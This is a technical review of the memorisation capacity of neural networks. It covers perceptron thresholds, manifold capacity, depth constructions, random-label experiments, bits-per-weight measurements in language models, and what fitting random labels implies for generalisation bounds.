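where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. As w runs through all real vectors, so does Aᵀw. The neuron can therefore fit labels on the correlated inputs exactly when it can fit them on the independent ones, and its zero-margin capacity is still 2. The same argument works for a fully connected committee. In a tree committee, it works only if the correlations stay within each neuron's block of inputs.

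If A is not invertible, the inputs span only r dimensions, and r replaces n in the thresholds. For example, if 100 of 1,000 pixels are always black and the rest vary freely, the neuron can memorise about 1,800 random labels instead of 2,000.

Correlations affect the margin. Suppose 500 of 1,000 coordinates have standard deviation 1 and the other 500 have standard deviation 0.01. The capacity is still about 2,000 points, but beyond about 1,000 points the neuron must use the small coordinates. Its best margin then drops to the order of 0.01, so a little noise in the inputs would undo the memorisation.

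With binary weights, even the zero-margin threshold can change, because Aᵀw is generally no longer binary. Suppose the coordinates come in identical pairs. The two binary weights on a pair add up to −2, 0 or 2, so there are only 3^(n/2) effectively different weight vectors, and by the first moment method the capacity is at most ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.79, below the usual 0.833. Adding a little independent noise to every coordinate makes A invertible and restores the capacity of real weights to 2, but should barely raise that of binary weights.

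### Random labels on real images

Cover's threshold does not require random inputs, so it also applies to photographs with coin-toss labels. Gerace and colleagues asked whether the Gaussian theory also predicts the minimum training loss on such data. They used four image collections:

- MNIST, which contains handwritten digits
- Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes
- CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs, here in greyscale
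- a reduced version of ImageNet, with 100,000 photographs in 200 classes

In the main experiments, they passed the images through a fixed transformation, either random weighted sums followed by a nonlinear function or a wavelet transform. The transformation also avoids problems such as pixels that are always black. They then trained a single neuron with the square or hinge loss, and on ImageNet also with the logistic loss.

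With a negligible penalty on the length of the weights, the results for the first three collections were indistinguishable from those for independent Gaussian inputs. With a larger penalty, the loss depends on the correlations, and it matched the prediction for a single Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the transformed images.

This is surprising because images form clusters, unlike a single Gaussian cloud. Gerace and colleagues explain the agreement by modelling the inputs as several Gaussian clouds. Random labels are independent of the clouds, so flipping the sign of the points labelled −1 moves about half of a cloud centred at μ to −μ. Any component of w along μ then raises half of the sums and lowers the other half by the same amount. Making w perpendicular to every centre avoids this and removes only one dimension per cloud, which is negligible if the number of clouds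 stays fixed as n grows. They prove that the positions of the centres do not affect the minimum loss. If all clouds have the same covariance, the loss is the same as for one cloud, and without a penalty the change of variables above shows that it doesn't depend on the covariance either.

The agreement is not exact if the clouds have very different covariances. When Gerace and colleagues constructed two clouds that vary mainly in different coordinates, the hinge loss differed slightly from the prediction for a single cloud. The square loss without a penalty does not show this deviation, because every mixture gives the same minimum. Images without the initial transformation also showed very small deviations. The proofs cover only convex losses, so universality is still a conjecture for the smallest number of misclassified points past capacity.

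### When one label is rare

Gardner showed in 1988 that unbalanced labels increase a neuron's capacity if the neuron has a bias, or if its inputs have a nonzero mean that can serve as one. Unbalanced labels make no difference if the neuron has no bias and the inputs are symmetric.

We can calculate the increase from shortfalls. Let f be the fraction of points with the rare label, and let the bias shift every sum by t towards the common label. This helps the common points and hurts the rare ones, so at the best t

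1/α_c = min over t of { f E[max(g+t, 0)²] + (1−f) E[max(g−t, 0)²] }.

With equal classes the best t is zero and the capacity is 2. For rarer labels, numerical minimisation gives:

| Share of the rare label | Points per weight | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 1.84 |
| 1% | 19 | 1.55 |
| 0.1% | 119 | 1.36 |

The last column is the capacity times the binary entropy of f, which is the information in one label. When the labels are unbalanced, the neuron memorises more labels but less information. As f approaches 0, the capacity grows like 1/(2f ln(1/f)), and the information falls towards 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per weight.

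### Clouds that must share a label

A classifier that recognises dogs should give the same answer for a dog seen from any angle. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, model this by replacing each data point with a cloud of points, called a manifold, that must all receive the same label. Each cloud's label is still an independent coin toss, and the load is now the number of clouds per input coordinate.

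The simplest cloud is a line segment from c − Ra to c + Ra, where c and a are independent Gaussian vectors. R is then the ratio of half the segment's length to the typical distance of its centre from the origin. If both ends are on the correct side of the boundary, so is everything between them. With the label absorbed into c and a, the condition is

w·c > R |w·a|.

As for a single point, we replace the two sums by independent normal numbers and find the average squared distance they must move to meet the condition. The pairs that meet it form a wedge in the plane, and averaging over all directions gives

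α_c = 1 / (½ + (2/π) arctan R).

For R = 0, the segments are points and the capacity is 2. For R = 0.5, it is about 1.26, so 1,000 weights can classify about 1,260 segments. As R grows without limit, the capacity falls toward 2/3.

At R = 1, the neuron can fit exactly one segment per weight, which Cover's count confirms. The two ends, c + a and c − a, are then independent Gaussian points, so a segment is as hard to classify as any two random points. At R = 0.5, the ends are closer together, and a neuron with 1,000 weights can fit about 2,520 ends, compared with 2,000 if each end had its own random label. Correlations between the inputs increase the number here because the correlated ends share a label. When R is greater than 1, the two ends tend to point in opposite directions, and having to share a label reduces the number below 2,000.

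#### Clouds with more dimensions

Chung and colleagues used the replica method to extend the formula to clouds of any shape that vary in D directions. The capacity lies between 2/(1+2D) and 2. The lower limit applies to clouds of unlimited size, because the weights must then be perpendicular to all D directions of every cloud. With m clouds, this leaves n − mD dimensions for separating the centres, and Cover's result requires m to be less than 2(n − mD).

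For balls of radius R, again relative to the distance of the centre, *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) gives the capacity at R = 1 as 2/(D+1), which agrees with the segment when D = 1. If D is large, the point of a ball nearest the boundary is closer to it than the centre by about R√D. Classifying the balls is therefore like classifying their centres with a margin, and the capacity is approximately Gardner's formula with

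κ = R√D / √(1 + R²).

For balls of dimension D = 25 and radius R = 0.2, κ is about 0.98 and the capacity is about 0.53 balls per weight. Doubling the radius reduces the capacity to about 0.23. When the radius is small, the capacity depends almost entirely on R√D, so doubling a ball's radius makes it about as hard to classify as quadrupling its dimension would. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) also uses this trade-off.

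Real clouds are rarely round. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) shows that the capacity for ellipsoids depends on all D radii, but long radii affect it much more than short ones. In an example from Chung and colleagues, each cloud has 200 dimensions, with ten long radii and 190 that are a tenth as long. When these clouds are small, they behave like balls with only about 14 dimensions, and simulated capacities agree with the theory.

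Rare labels raise the capacity less when the clouds are large. According to Chung and colleagues, they raise it only if f times the squared radius is well below one. If that product is well above one, the capacity stays near 1/D no matter how rare the label is.

### Continuous targets

Some tasks require a number, such as an object's position, instead of one of two labels. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) calls a data set regressible if there is a vector w such that w·x is within a tolerance ε of the target for every point x of every cloud.

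For single points and zero tolerance, the capacity is 1, the same threshold as for the square loss. The capacity increases with the tolerance. For independent Gaussian targets, the paper's formula gives about 1.85 when the tolerance ε is one standard deviation of the targets. As with labels, the capacity falls when the clouds have a larger radius or more dimensions.

The theory also provides a way to measure capacity on real data. Slatton and colleagues project a data set onto random subspaces and find the smallest dimension in which suitable weights exist at least half the time. The capacity is the number of clouds divided by this dimension. They applied this method to recordings from the visual system of macaques looking at objects of varying size and position. They divided each variable into five ranges, with the responses to 15 images in each range. Capacity was higher in visual area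 V4 than in the raw pixels, and higher still in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of processing.

### Inputs made of tokens

Language models represent each token, a word or part of a word, by a vector called its embedding. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model that takes a sequence of L embeddings with p coordinates each. The model multiplies the embedding at each position by a separate p × p matrix and adds up the results to give another vector with p coordinates. It has Lp² weights.

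The memorisation task pairs random sequences with random target directions. If the output only needs a positive component along the target, which is the weakest requirement, the model can store 2p² pairs per position, again two per weight. Cover's count explains this result because the component is a weighted sum of products of target and input coordinates, so each pair places one condition on a single neuron with Lp² weights. The products are not independent, but they are in general position, as the count requires.

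Stricter requirements reduce the capacity sharply. If the output must lie within 45 degrees of the target, the capacity is 2p pairs per position, or 2/p per weight. This condition has the same geometry, and so the same capacity per weight, as that for a ball with R = 1 and D = p − 1. If the output must match the target direction almost exactly, the capacity is p²/(p − ½). Matching the direction takes p − 1 equations, which use up one weight each, and one sign condition, which uses up half a weight. For p = 64, the three requirements allow 8,192, 128 and about 64.5 pairs per position.

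Bocchi and colleagues derived these values with the replica method and checked them in simulations with sequences of 1,000 vectors and p up to 4. The embeddings in these calculations can point in any direction. The paper also considers a finite vocabulary, but only for learning a rule, not for memorising random pairs.

### What a noise capacity predicts for natural data

Suppose a neuron with real weights reads 1,000 features from each of 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs. If the inputs are in general position, the neuron has practically no chance of fitting labels chosen by coin toss, because it can fit such labels for only about 2,000 photographs.

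We cannot predict from the capacity whether the same neuron can separate the cats from the dogs, because the true labels are one particular labelling, closely tied to the inputs. With up to 1,000 photographs in general position, the neuron can fit any labels, including the true ones. Beyond that, whether it can fit the true labels depends on where the cats and dogs lie in the space of features. If they form two well-separated clouds, the neuron can fit any number of photographs, but if the clouds overlap, it may fail well before 2,000.

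Manifold capacity is closer to natural tasks because all views of an object share a label. But the labels are still random, so it estimates how many kinds of object a neuron can divide into two arbitrary groups. The theory also assumes that the clouds have random positions and orientations, and Chung and colleagues note that real data may require extending it.

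## How does capacity grow in larger networks, and what do trained ones store?

For networks with many neurons and layers, theorists study how the number of points a network can memorise grows with its number of weights, W, rather than where the exact threshold lies. For sign neurons, the number of points grows in proportion to W, up to logarithmic factors.

### An upper limit from counting

Take any layered network of N sign neurons with W weights in total, counting biases as weights, and feed it m inputs. By Cover's formula, a first-layer neuron with k weights can label the inputs in at most C(m, k) ways, which is at most (em/k)ᵏ when m is at least k. Once we fix the labellings that the first layer produces, each neuron in the second layer receives m definite inputs, so Cover's formula limits it in the same way. Continuing to the output, we find that the number of labellings the whole network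 can produce is at most the product of the limits for its neurons. For a given W, this product is largest when every neuron has W/N weights, which gives

(eNm/W)ᵂ.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, used this count to bound the VC dimension. At m = 2W log₂(eN) points, the count is smaller than 2ᵐ, so there is at least one labelling the network cannot produce. The VC dimension is therefore at most 2W log₂(eN). A network has no more neurons than weights, so this bound grows no faster than order W log W.

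The count also limits how many random labels the network can memorise, whatever the inputs are. With a thousand neurons and a million weights, it falls below 2ᵐ at about 15.3 million points. Beyond that, the share of labellings within reach shrinks exponentially. (For committees, the same equation gave the counting bound.)

*Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (Maass, 1994) proved that a network's VC dimension can grow faster than its number of weights, W. Many researchers had expected a limit of order W, without the logarithm, because a single neuron's VC dimension equals its number of weights. Maass's network has two hidden layers, and its adjustable weights are whole numbers between 1 and n, so each takes log₂ n bits to write down. Pairs of neurons test whether a weight equals a number given in the input, which lets the network read back a constant fraction of those bits. With about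 16n² weights, it can produce every labelling of n² log₂ n specially chosen inputs.

That is (log₂ n)/16 points per weight, which grows with n but exceeds the two points per weight of a single neuron only when n is above four billion.

### Cutting the data into slices

Eric Baum showed in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) that a network with one hidden layer can store about one point per weight. For m points in general position in n dimensions, m/n hidden neurons, rounded up, are enough to produce any labelling, whereas earlier constructions needed m−1.

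The construction collects points on hyperplanes. Suppose that +1 is the rarer label, so at most m/2 points have it, and divide these points into groups of n. A hyperplane, not necessarily through the origin, passes through the n points of each group, and general position guarantees that it misses all the other points. Two copies of the hyperplane, shifted slightly to either side, bound a thin slice that contains only this group. Two hidden neurons can mark the slice by both outputting +1 inside it and opposite signs outside it. The outputs of all the hidden neurons then sum to 2 for a point in one of the slices and 0 for every other point, so the output neuron only needs a threshold of 1.

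Each of the m/(2n) groups has two neurons, so the network has m/n hidden neurons with n weights each, plus biases. For example, 100 hidden neurons are enough to store 10,000 points in 100 dimensions.

Random sign vectors are not always in general position, but Baum and Haussler adapted the slices to them. Their proof uses the fact that the span of somewhat fewer than n random sign vectors rarely contains another sign vector. Xie later used the same kind of fact to count Boolean functions. With high probability, the resulting network stores nearly half a point per weight. The theorem applies only when n exceeds e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

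### What depth buys

Baum also asked whether a deeper network could store m points with only about √m neurons. The counting bound does not rule this out, because two successive layers of √m neurons have m connections between them. Such a network would need far fewer neurons than Baum's slicing construction when the inputs have few coordinates. For a million points in 20 dimensions, the slicing construction needs 50,000 hidden neurons because each has only 20 weights, whereas two layers of 1,000 neurons share a million connections.

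Capacity is harder to determine for networks of sign neurons because each neuron passes on only one bit. Neurons that output graded values can encode information about a point in the size of a signal, and researchers settled several such cases first. *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations* (Vershynin, 2020) later answered the question almost completely for sign neurons.

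Vershynin's network first makes the inputs nearly orthogonal. Its early layers have random Gaussian weights and high thresholds, so each neuron outputs 1 for only a few inputs and 0 for the rest. With 10,000 neurons in a layer and a 1% chance of a 1, each input becomes a list with about 100 ones. Two independent lists both have a 1 in only about one position, so the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.01. The lists for two nearby inputs are not independent, but a high threshold makes them differ much more than the inputs did. Two layers are enough. The first makes the inputs roughly orthogonal, and the second brings the cosines down to about one over the square root of the width.

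Let vₖ be the list for point k, scaled to unit length. To store labels 0 and 1, let w be the sum of the vectors of all points with label 1, each multiplied by a random sign. For a point with label 1, w·vₖ is +1 or −1 plus some noise, and for a point with label 0 it is only noise. Two neurons can detect whether the size of w·vₖ exceeds one half. The random signs are needed because the cosines between the vectors are never negative. If 100 points have label 1, cosines of 0.01 would add up to 1 without the signs, which is as large as the signal. With the signs they mostly cancel, leaving noise of about 0.1.

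One such detector can store a number of points roughly proportional to the width of the layer before it. Dividing the data into batches, with a separate detector for each, lets the network store more. The total number of points stored is then proportional to the number of connections between the two layers, as Baum had hoped.

The theorem guarantees that the network can memorise m points if it has at least C·m·log⁵m connections, where C is an unspecified constant and connections in the first two layers are not counted. For a million points, log⁵m is about 500,000, so the result describes how capacity grows but gives little information about any actual network.

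Vershynin also shows how to rearrange the shallow construction into a deep, narrow network with a similar number of connections. In this construction, adding layers beyond the first few does not increase capacity per weight. Baum asked about a different benefit, using fewer neurons.

Depth can reduce the number of weights needed far more when neurons output graded values. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, report a 2022 result by Gal Vardi and colleagues for networks of ReLUs. Such networks, with constant width and about √m layers, can memorise m well-separated points using about n + √m weights, up to logarithmic factors. The labels still contain m bits, so if n is small, each weight has to hold about √m bits. For a million points, that is around a thousand bits per weight, whereas standard number formats have 16 or 32.

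### Worst-case points and random points

A construction that has to work for every data set needs some assumption about how close the points may be. Vershynin explains why with points on a line. Each first-layer neuron changes its output at no more than one place on the line, so k neurons divide it into at most k+1 segments. Two points in the same segment produce the same first-layer output, so later layers cannot give them different labels. The first layer therefore needs almost as many neurons as there are points, however large the rest of the network is.

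Let δ be the smallest distance between any two data points, all of which lie on the unit sphere. In Vershynin's construction, the number of neurons grows like e^(1/δ²) as δ shrinks. Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021) reduced this to about 1/δ in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*. At δ = 0.1, e^(1/δ²) is about 10⁴³ and 1/δ is 10.

The first layer of Rajput and colleagues' network only has to give each point a different list of outputs. A random hyperplane separates two points at an angle δ with probability δ/π, so k random neurons all fail to separate them with probability (1 − δ/π)ᵏ. There are about m²/2 pairs of points, and (2π/δ) ln m neurons are enough to separate them all with positive probability. For a million points at least 0.1 radians apart, that is fewer than 900 neurons. Later layers compress the lists to a length of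 order log m, then expand them so that groups of about √m points become linearly independent. A single neuron can then store the labels of one group. The network has about 1/δ + √m neurons and n/δ + m weights, up to logarithmic factors. Rajput and colleagues also found data sets for which any network of sign neurons needs at least about 1/√δ neurons in its first layer, so some dependence on δ is unavoidable.

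Random points in high dimensions are far apart even without that assumption. Among a million random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the closest two are typically about 77 degrees apart, so δ hardly matters. If the points are close enough to orthogonal from the start, Vershynin's network can skip the two preparatory layers, and all its connections count towards storage.

But the worst-case theorems do not give a sharp threshold for random points. A single neuron has one because Cover's count is the same for all points in general position. Vershynin quotes Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin as saying that the capacity of networks with several layers can vary between sets of points in general position.

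Natural data with their true labels can be much easier to fit than either case. Dirksen and colleagues construct a network for a particular labelled data set by covering each class with balls that avoid the other class. Far from the boundary between the classes, a few large balls are enough. The size of the network depends on the number and size of the balls, not the number of points, so it can stay the same as more data arrive. Random labels remove this advantage because neighbouring points often have different labels, so most balls contain only one point.

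### A random hidden layer

The constructions so far choose most of their weights to suit the task. A simpler approach is to draw the hidden weights at random and train only the output neuron, which linear programming can do. This can memorise any labels if the hidden outputs for the m points are linearly independent. *Rank Lifting and Random Non-Linear Maps* (Drago, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) studies how wide a layer of random sign neurons must be for this. Its bound for inputs in general dimension grows exponentially with m.

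In September 2026, Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, reduced the required width to

(8π/θ) · max(m, 4 ln(1/ε)),

where ε is the allowed probability of failure and no two inputs are within an angle θ of being parallel or opposite. For nearly orthogonal inputs and moderate ε, this is about 16 hidden neurons per point.

The proof adds the hidden neurons one at a time. Each neuron produces a list of m signs, one for each point. As long as these lists do not span all m dimensions, there are numbers a₁, …, aₘ, not all zero, for which the sum Σaₖzₖ is zero for every list z so far. A new neuron with random weights g adds a dimension if its list makes the sum nonzero. To bound the probability of this, the proof compares g with a slightly shifted copy that has the same distribution. If the shift changes the neuron's output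 at exactly one point with aₖ ≠ 0, the sum changes by 2aₖ, so it must be nonzero for g or for the copy. A shift of the right size does this with probability at least θ/(2π). Since g and its copy are equally likely to give a nonzero sum, a random neuron adds a dimension with probability at least θ/(4π). About 4πm/θ neurons are enough on average, and the theorem uses twice that number to allow for unlucky draws.

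Fitting every labelling requires at least m neurons, so the dependence on m is optimal for fixed θ. Fitting only random labels should require fewer. If the hidden outputs were in general position, slightly more than m/2 neurons would be enough, by Cover's result.

Even with linear independence, the output neuron may need enormous weights. Becchetti and colleagues also prove that increasing the width by logarithmic factors guarantees a margin for every labelling.

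### Random labels in practice

The best-known experiment on memorisation in deep networks dates from 2016. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, replaced each label with a random choice among the ten classes, and trained standard image networks with unchanged settings:

| Network | Weights | Training error on random labels |
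|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 0% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0.18% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 0% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 0.66% |

On new images, all five networks were right about 10% of the time, the rate of random guessing. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels, and they started to fit these sooner than real images with random labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

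The result surprised many researchers because of what it implied for theories of generalisation, but it was an easy test of capacity. A random choice among ten classes contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so the 50,000 labels contain about 166,000 bits, which is only 0.10 to 0.14 bits per weight for these networks. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and 2m + n weights that can fit any m labels.

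Attri and Guth looked for the limit by varying the width of a convolutional network and the number of images, m, with at most 100 passes through the data. For random labels on real images, the width needed for a perfect fit grew roughly as m^0.4. The number of weights grows approximately with the square of the width, so 16 times as many images required about three times the width and nine times the weights. If the number of images fitted per weight were constant, the exponent would be 0.5. With random pixels, the exponent was between 0.5 and 0.7 when the batch size stayed fixed.

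### Bits per weight in language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so we can measure partial memorisation. If the model gives the correct token probability P, a standard compression method can encode that token in about −log₂ P bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used this encoding length to measure how much information a model stores about random data.

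Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore contained 11 bits, and each sequence contained 704 bits. If a trained model can encode one of these random sequences in 100 bits, it has memorised 604 bits of that sequence.

They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 100,000 to 20 million weights and one to eight layers, for a million steps each. For every model, they varied the number of sequences and repeated the training with five random seeds. As the data set grew, the stored information rose and then levelled off at close to 3.6 bits per weight across the range of model sizes. The largest model for which they list a capacity has 6.86 million weights and stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences.

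Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each weight raised the average amount stored per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits stored no data.

Other setups give different values. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small two-layer Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict one random label from four input tokens. The stored information grew by about 0.785 bits per additional weight. The two studies differ in their data, architecture and training, so the gap between 0.785 and 3.6 can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

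*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. An adapter for the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits per adapter weight. The highest reading came from the largest data set tested, so the true limit may be higher.

| Model | Bits per weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One sign neuron, real weights | 2 | proven capacity |
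| One sign neuron, binary weights | 0.83 | proven capacity |
| GPT-2 architecture, 16-bit weights | 3.51 | highest level reached in training |
| GPT-2 architecture, 32-bit weights | 3.83 | highest level reached in training |
| Two-layer Transformers | 0.785 | highest level reached in training |
| Adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.00 | highest level reached in training |

### Why a measured maximum is only a lower bound

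The two bits for a sign neuron are a proven threshold, but the measurements for trained networks are only lower bounds. Training found weights that store this much, and weights that store more may also exist. Morris and colleagues make the same point about their own figures, since gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best weights.

Estimating capacity with a search algorithm can give a value that is much too low. For the neuron with binary weights, the Monte Carlo search described earlier would give about 0.55 instead of 0.833, and even the best heuristics would underestimate the capacity.

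The amount of training matters too. In one of Morris and colleagues' models, the two largest data sets, of 4 and 8 million sequences, ended about 18% and 45% below the level reached with smaller ones. They expect both readings to rise with longer training. Song and Ye found that the number of passes needed to memorise random labels grows exponentially with the fraction f of the measured capacity that the labels take up, approximately as

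12 · e^(11.1f)

for f between 0.02 and 0.51. Filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and filling half takes about 3,100.

The measure can also miss some of what a model has learned. In the adapter study, a sequence counts towards memorisation only if the model can encode it in fewer than 704 bits. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits for a random sequence, because its predictions were suited to ordinary text. Training on the largest data set reduced this to about 840 bits for unseen random sequences, so the adapter had learned what random tokens look like, but its measured memorisation was still zero.

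A true upper bound must hold for every choice of weights. The W log W argument gives such a bound for sign neurons, but it does not apply to Transformers, whose neurons output graded values. No network can store more bits of information than its weights contain. With 16-bit weights, the capacity could therefore lie anywhere between the measured 3.5 bits per weight and the limit of 16.

A network with room to memorise its training data also does not necessarily do so. Song and Ye trained the same kind of Transformer on division modulo a prime, using half of all possible questions. For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits if treated as random, and storing them at 0.785 bits per weight would take about 55,000 weights. Some models larger than this still learned the rule without memorising the answers first. Only considerably larger models consistently reached maximum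 training accuracy well before maximum accuracy on new questions, a delay known as grokking. Grokking began at roughly the model size where memorising random labels becomes faster than learning the rule.

### Same labels, different networks

Two networks that have memorised the same random labels could still give different outputs on all other inputs. To test whether they do, Attri and Guth trained 20 convolutional networks, differing only in their initial weights, on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels.

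By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. They disagreed on new images, and the disagreement grew during training while each network became more confident in its answers. Across different initial weights, the label predicted for a given new image was uniformly distributed over the ten classes. By contrast, twenty networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images.

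This rules out one simple account of memorisation, in which every network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image and all of them measure similarity the same way. Twenty such networks would also agree on new images. The networks disagreed even more on images of random pixels, about as much as they would if their answers were independent.

However, the networks do not store each label in isolation. In a separate experiment, Attri and Guth counted how many times they had to show a network each image before it got 95% of the random labels right. With a fixed batch size, the number was approximately 35 + 75,000/m for m images, or about 59 presentations for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. The number may fall partly because a larger data set leads to more weight updates in each pass. But it also fell when they increased the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the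 data, which kept the number of updates per pass nearly constant. They cannot yet explain why learning some labels would make it easier to learn other, unrelated ones.

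## What does the ability to fit random labels say about generalisation?

The experiments in which deep networks fitted random labels caused surprise because a standard guarantee of generalisation depends on how badly a model fits such labels. The guarantee uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in a class can match coin tosses. For m points with coin-toss labels yₖ, it is

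R = E[ max over f of (1/m) Σ yₖ f(xₖ) ],

where f runs over all classifiers in the class and E averages over the points and labels. A correct answer adds 1 to the sum and a mistake subtracts 1, so a classifier that makes a fraction e of mistakes scores 1 − 2e. Therefore

R = 1 − 2 E[e_min],

where e_min is the smallest training error that any classifier in the class achieves on the random labels. Abbara and colleagues point out that physicists had been calculating this error for decades, under the name of ground-state energy, without connecting it to learning theory.

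The guarantee says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R + √(log(1/δ)/m),

where the test error is the fraction of mistakes on new points. It holds whatever rule produces the labels. The last term vanishes for large data sets, so a classifier that fits its training data perfectly has a test error of at most about R.

Below capacity, e_min is zero with high probability, so R is close to 1 and the guarantee is only that the test error is at most 100%. The guarantee is better than coin tossing only if R is below one half, which means that even the best classifier gets more than a quarter of the random labels wrong. For a single neuron with real weights, the Gardner–Derrida formula predicts that this happens at about 28 points per weight, though the true load is probably somewhat lower.

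A guarantee that covers every possible labelling cannot be much stronger. If the labels are coin tosses, the best-fitting classifier has training error e_min and test error one half, a gap of R/2.

### One guarantee for every classifier

A model that can fit any labels may still generalise, despite the traditional slogan, quoted by Farné and colleagues, that "generalization begins where memorization ends". The ability to fit any labels makes the upper bound on the test error uninformative, because the bound has to hold for every classifier in the class. Training selects only one of these classifiers, and its test error can still be small.

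We can test the conclusion with labels that follow a rule. Suppose a hidden sign neuron, the teacher, labels Gaussian inputs, and another sign neuron, the student, learns from the labelled examples. If the angle between their weight vectors is θ, they disagree on a fraction θ/π of new points, which is the student's test error.

Some students fit the training data without learning anything about the teacher. If a student's weight vector is perpendicular to the teacher's, the student uses only the part of each input that has no influence on the label, so the labels are random with respect to that part. By Cover's result, such a student can still memorise nearly 2n points with its n−1 remaining weights. It makes no mistakes in training but is wrong on exactly half of all new points. Below capacity, therefore, no guarantee that covers every student with a perfect fit can be better than chance,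 even though the labels follow a rule.

Most students with a perfect fit do much better. Given the data, the teacher is a random member of the solution set, so a typical solution overlaps with the teacher as much as with another typical solution. If this overlap is q, a typical solution has a test error of arccos(q)/π. The best possible predictor uses the average of all solutions and has a test error of arccos(√q)/π. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the replica formula for q in this and many related models in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*.

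Solving that formula numerically gives the last two columns below. Hebb's rule, which adds up the flipped points, has a test error of arctan(√(π/(2α)))/π. The guarantee column uses the Gardner–Derrida formula for e_min.

| Points per weight | Guarantee from R | Hebb's rule | Typical solution | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 29% | 34% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 23% | 24% | 17% |
| 5 | 83% | 16% | 12% | 8% |
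| 10 | 68% | 12% | 6% | 4% |

The test error is already well below one half before the load reaches 2, when the neuron could still have memorised random labels, and it keeps falling smoothly as the load passes 2.

Some ordinary training methods come close to the best possible error. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) proves formulas for the test error of students that minimise a convex loss. At large loads, the best possible error is about 0.442/α, and the weights with the largest margin achieve 0.500/α. Logistic regression with a well-chosen penalty on the length of the weights differs from the optimum by about 0.00001. The square loss is much worse, with an error of about 0.24/√α.

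The guarantee from R also shrinks only like 1/√α. At 100 points per weight, it is at least 8%, because Hebb's rule alone fits 54% of random labels, while the largest-margin student is wrong on 0.5% of new points. A standard bound based on the margin is worse. It grows like √α, because the margin shrinks roughly like 1/α as data accumulate. Aubin and colleagues cite a replica calculation in which some weight vectors have a gap of order 1/√α between training and test error. A guarantee that covers all weight vectors at once therefore cannot shrink faster than that. They know of no general criterion for when a training method achieves the faster rate.

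The contrast is sharper in a fully connected committee with d hidden neurons, where R stays at 1 up to a load of order √(ln d) points per weight. Abbara and colleagues report that if another committee of the same kind supplies the labels, the test error falls in inverse proportion to the load at large loads. Extremely wide committees therefore have a small test error over a range of loads where the guarantee gives no information about it.

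A perfect fit also doesn't show that a larger network will generalise. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied ReLU networks on data whose two classes are at least a fixed distance apart. They proved that for almost any such distribution, and for any number m of training points, some network with about √m weights fits all the points but fails to generalise. They also proved that a fixed number of weights, N, is enough to fit any sample from the distribution, and that networks that fit the data with at most N weights generalise once there are about N² training points (up to logarithmic factors).

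### Why the test error can peak

A student trained with the square loss can get worse with more data. The teacher's label is the sign of w*·x, which no linear function reproduces exactly. For a teacher of unit length, the best linear approximation is √(2/π)·w*·x, and the remainder, which has variance 1 − 2/π, acts like noise.

Below a load of 1, many weight vectors reproduce every label exactly, and the usual choice is the shortest. As the load approaches 1, fewer are left, and the shortest one grows enormously long, because the equations barely determine some directions in weight space and small errors in the labels get multiplied there. At a load of 1 the noise swamps the signal completely. Past it, the equations no longer have an exact solution, and the least-squares fit averages the noise out. The angle to the teacher is then given by

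tan² θ = (π/2 − 1)/(α − 1).

The test error of the shortest solution rises from about 33% at a load of 0.6 to 38% at 0.9 and 50% at 1, then falls to 37% at 1.1 and 21% at 2.

One can also cross the threshold by adding weights to a model while keeping the data fixed. The test error then rises as the number of weights approaches the number of points, and can fall again once weights outnumber points, because training can then select among many perfect fits. This pattern, called double descent, attracted wide attention around 2019, though Aubin and colleagues trace the peak to work by Manfred Opper and co-authors in 1990.

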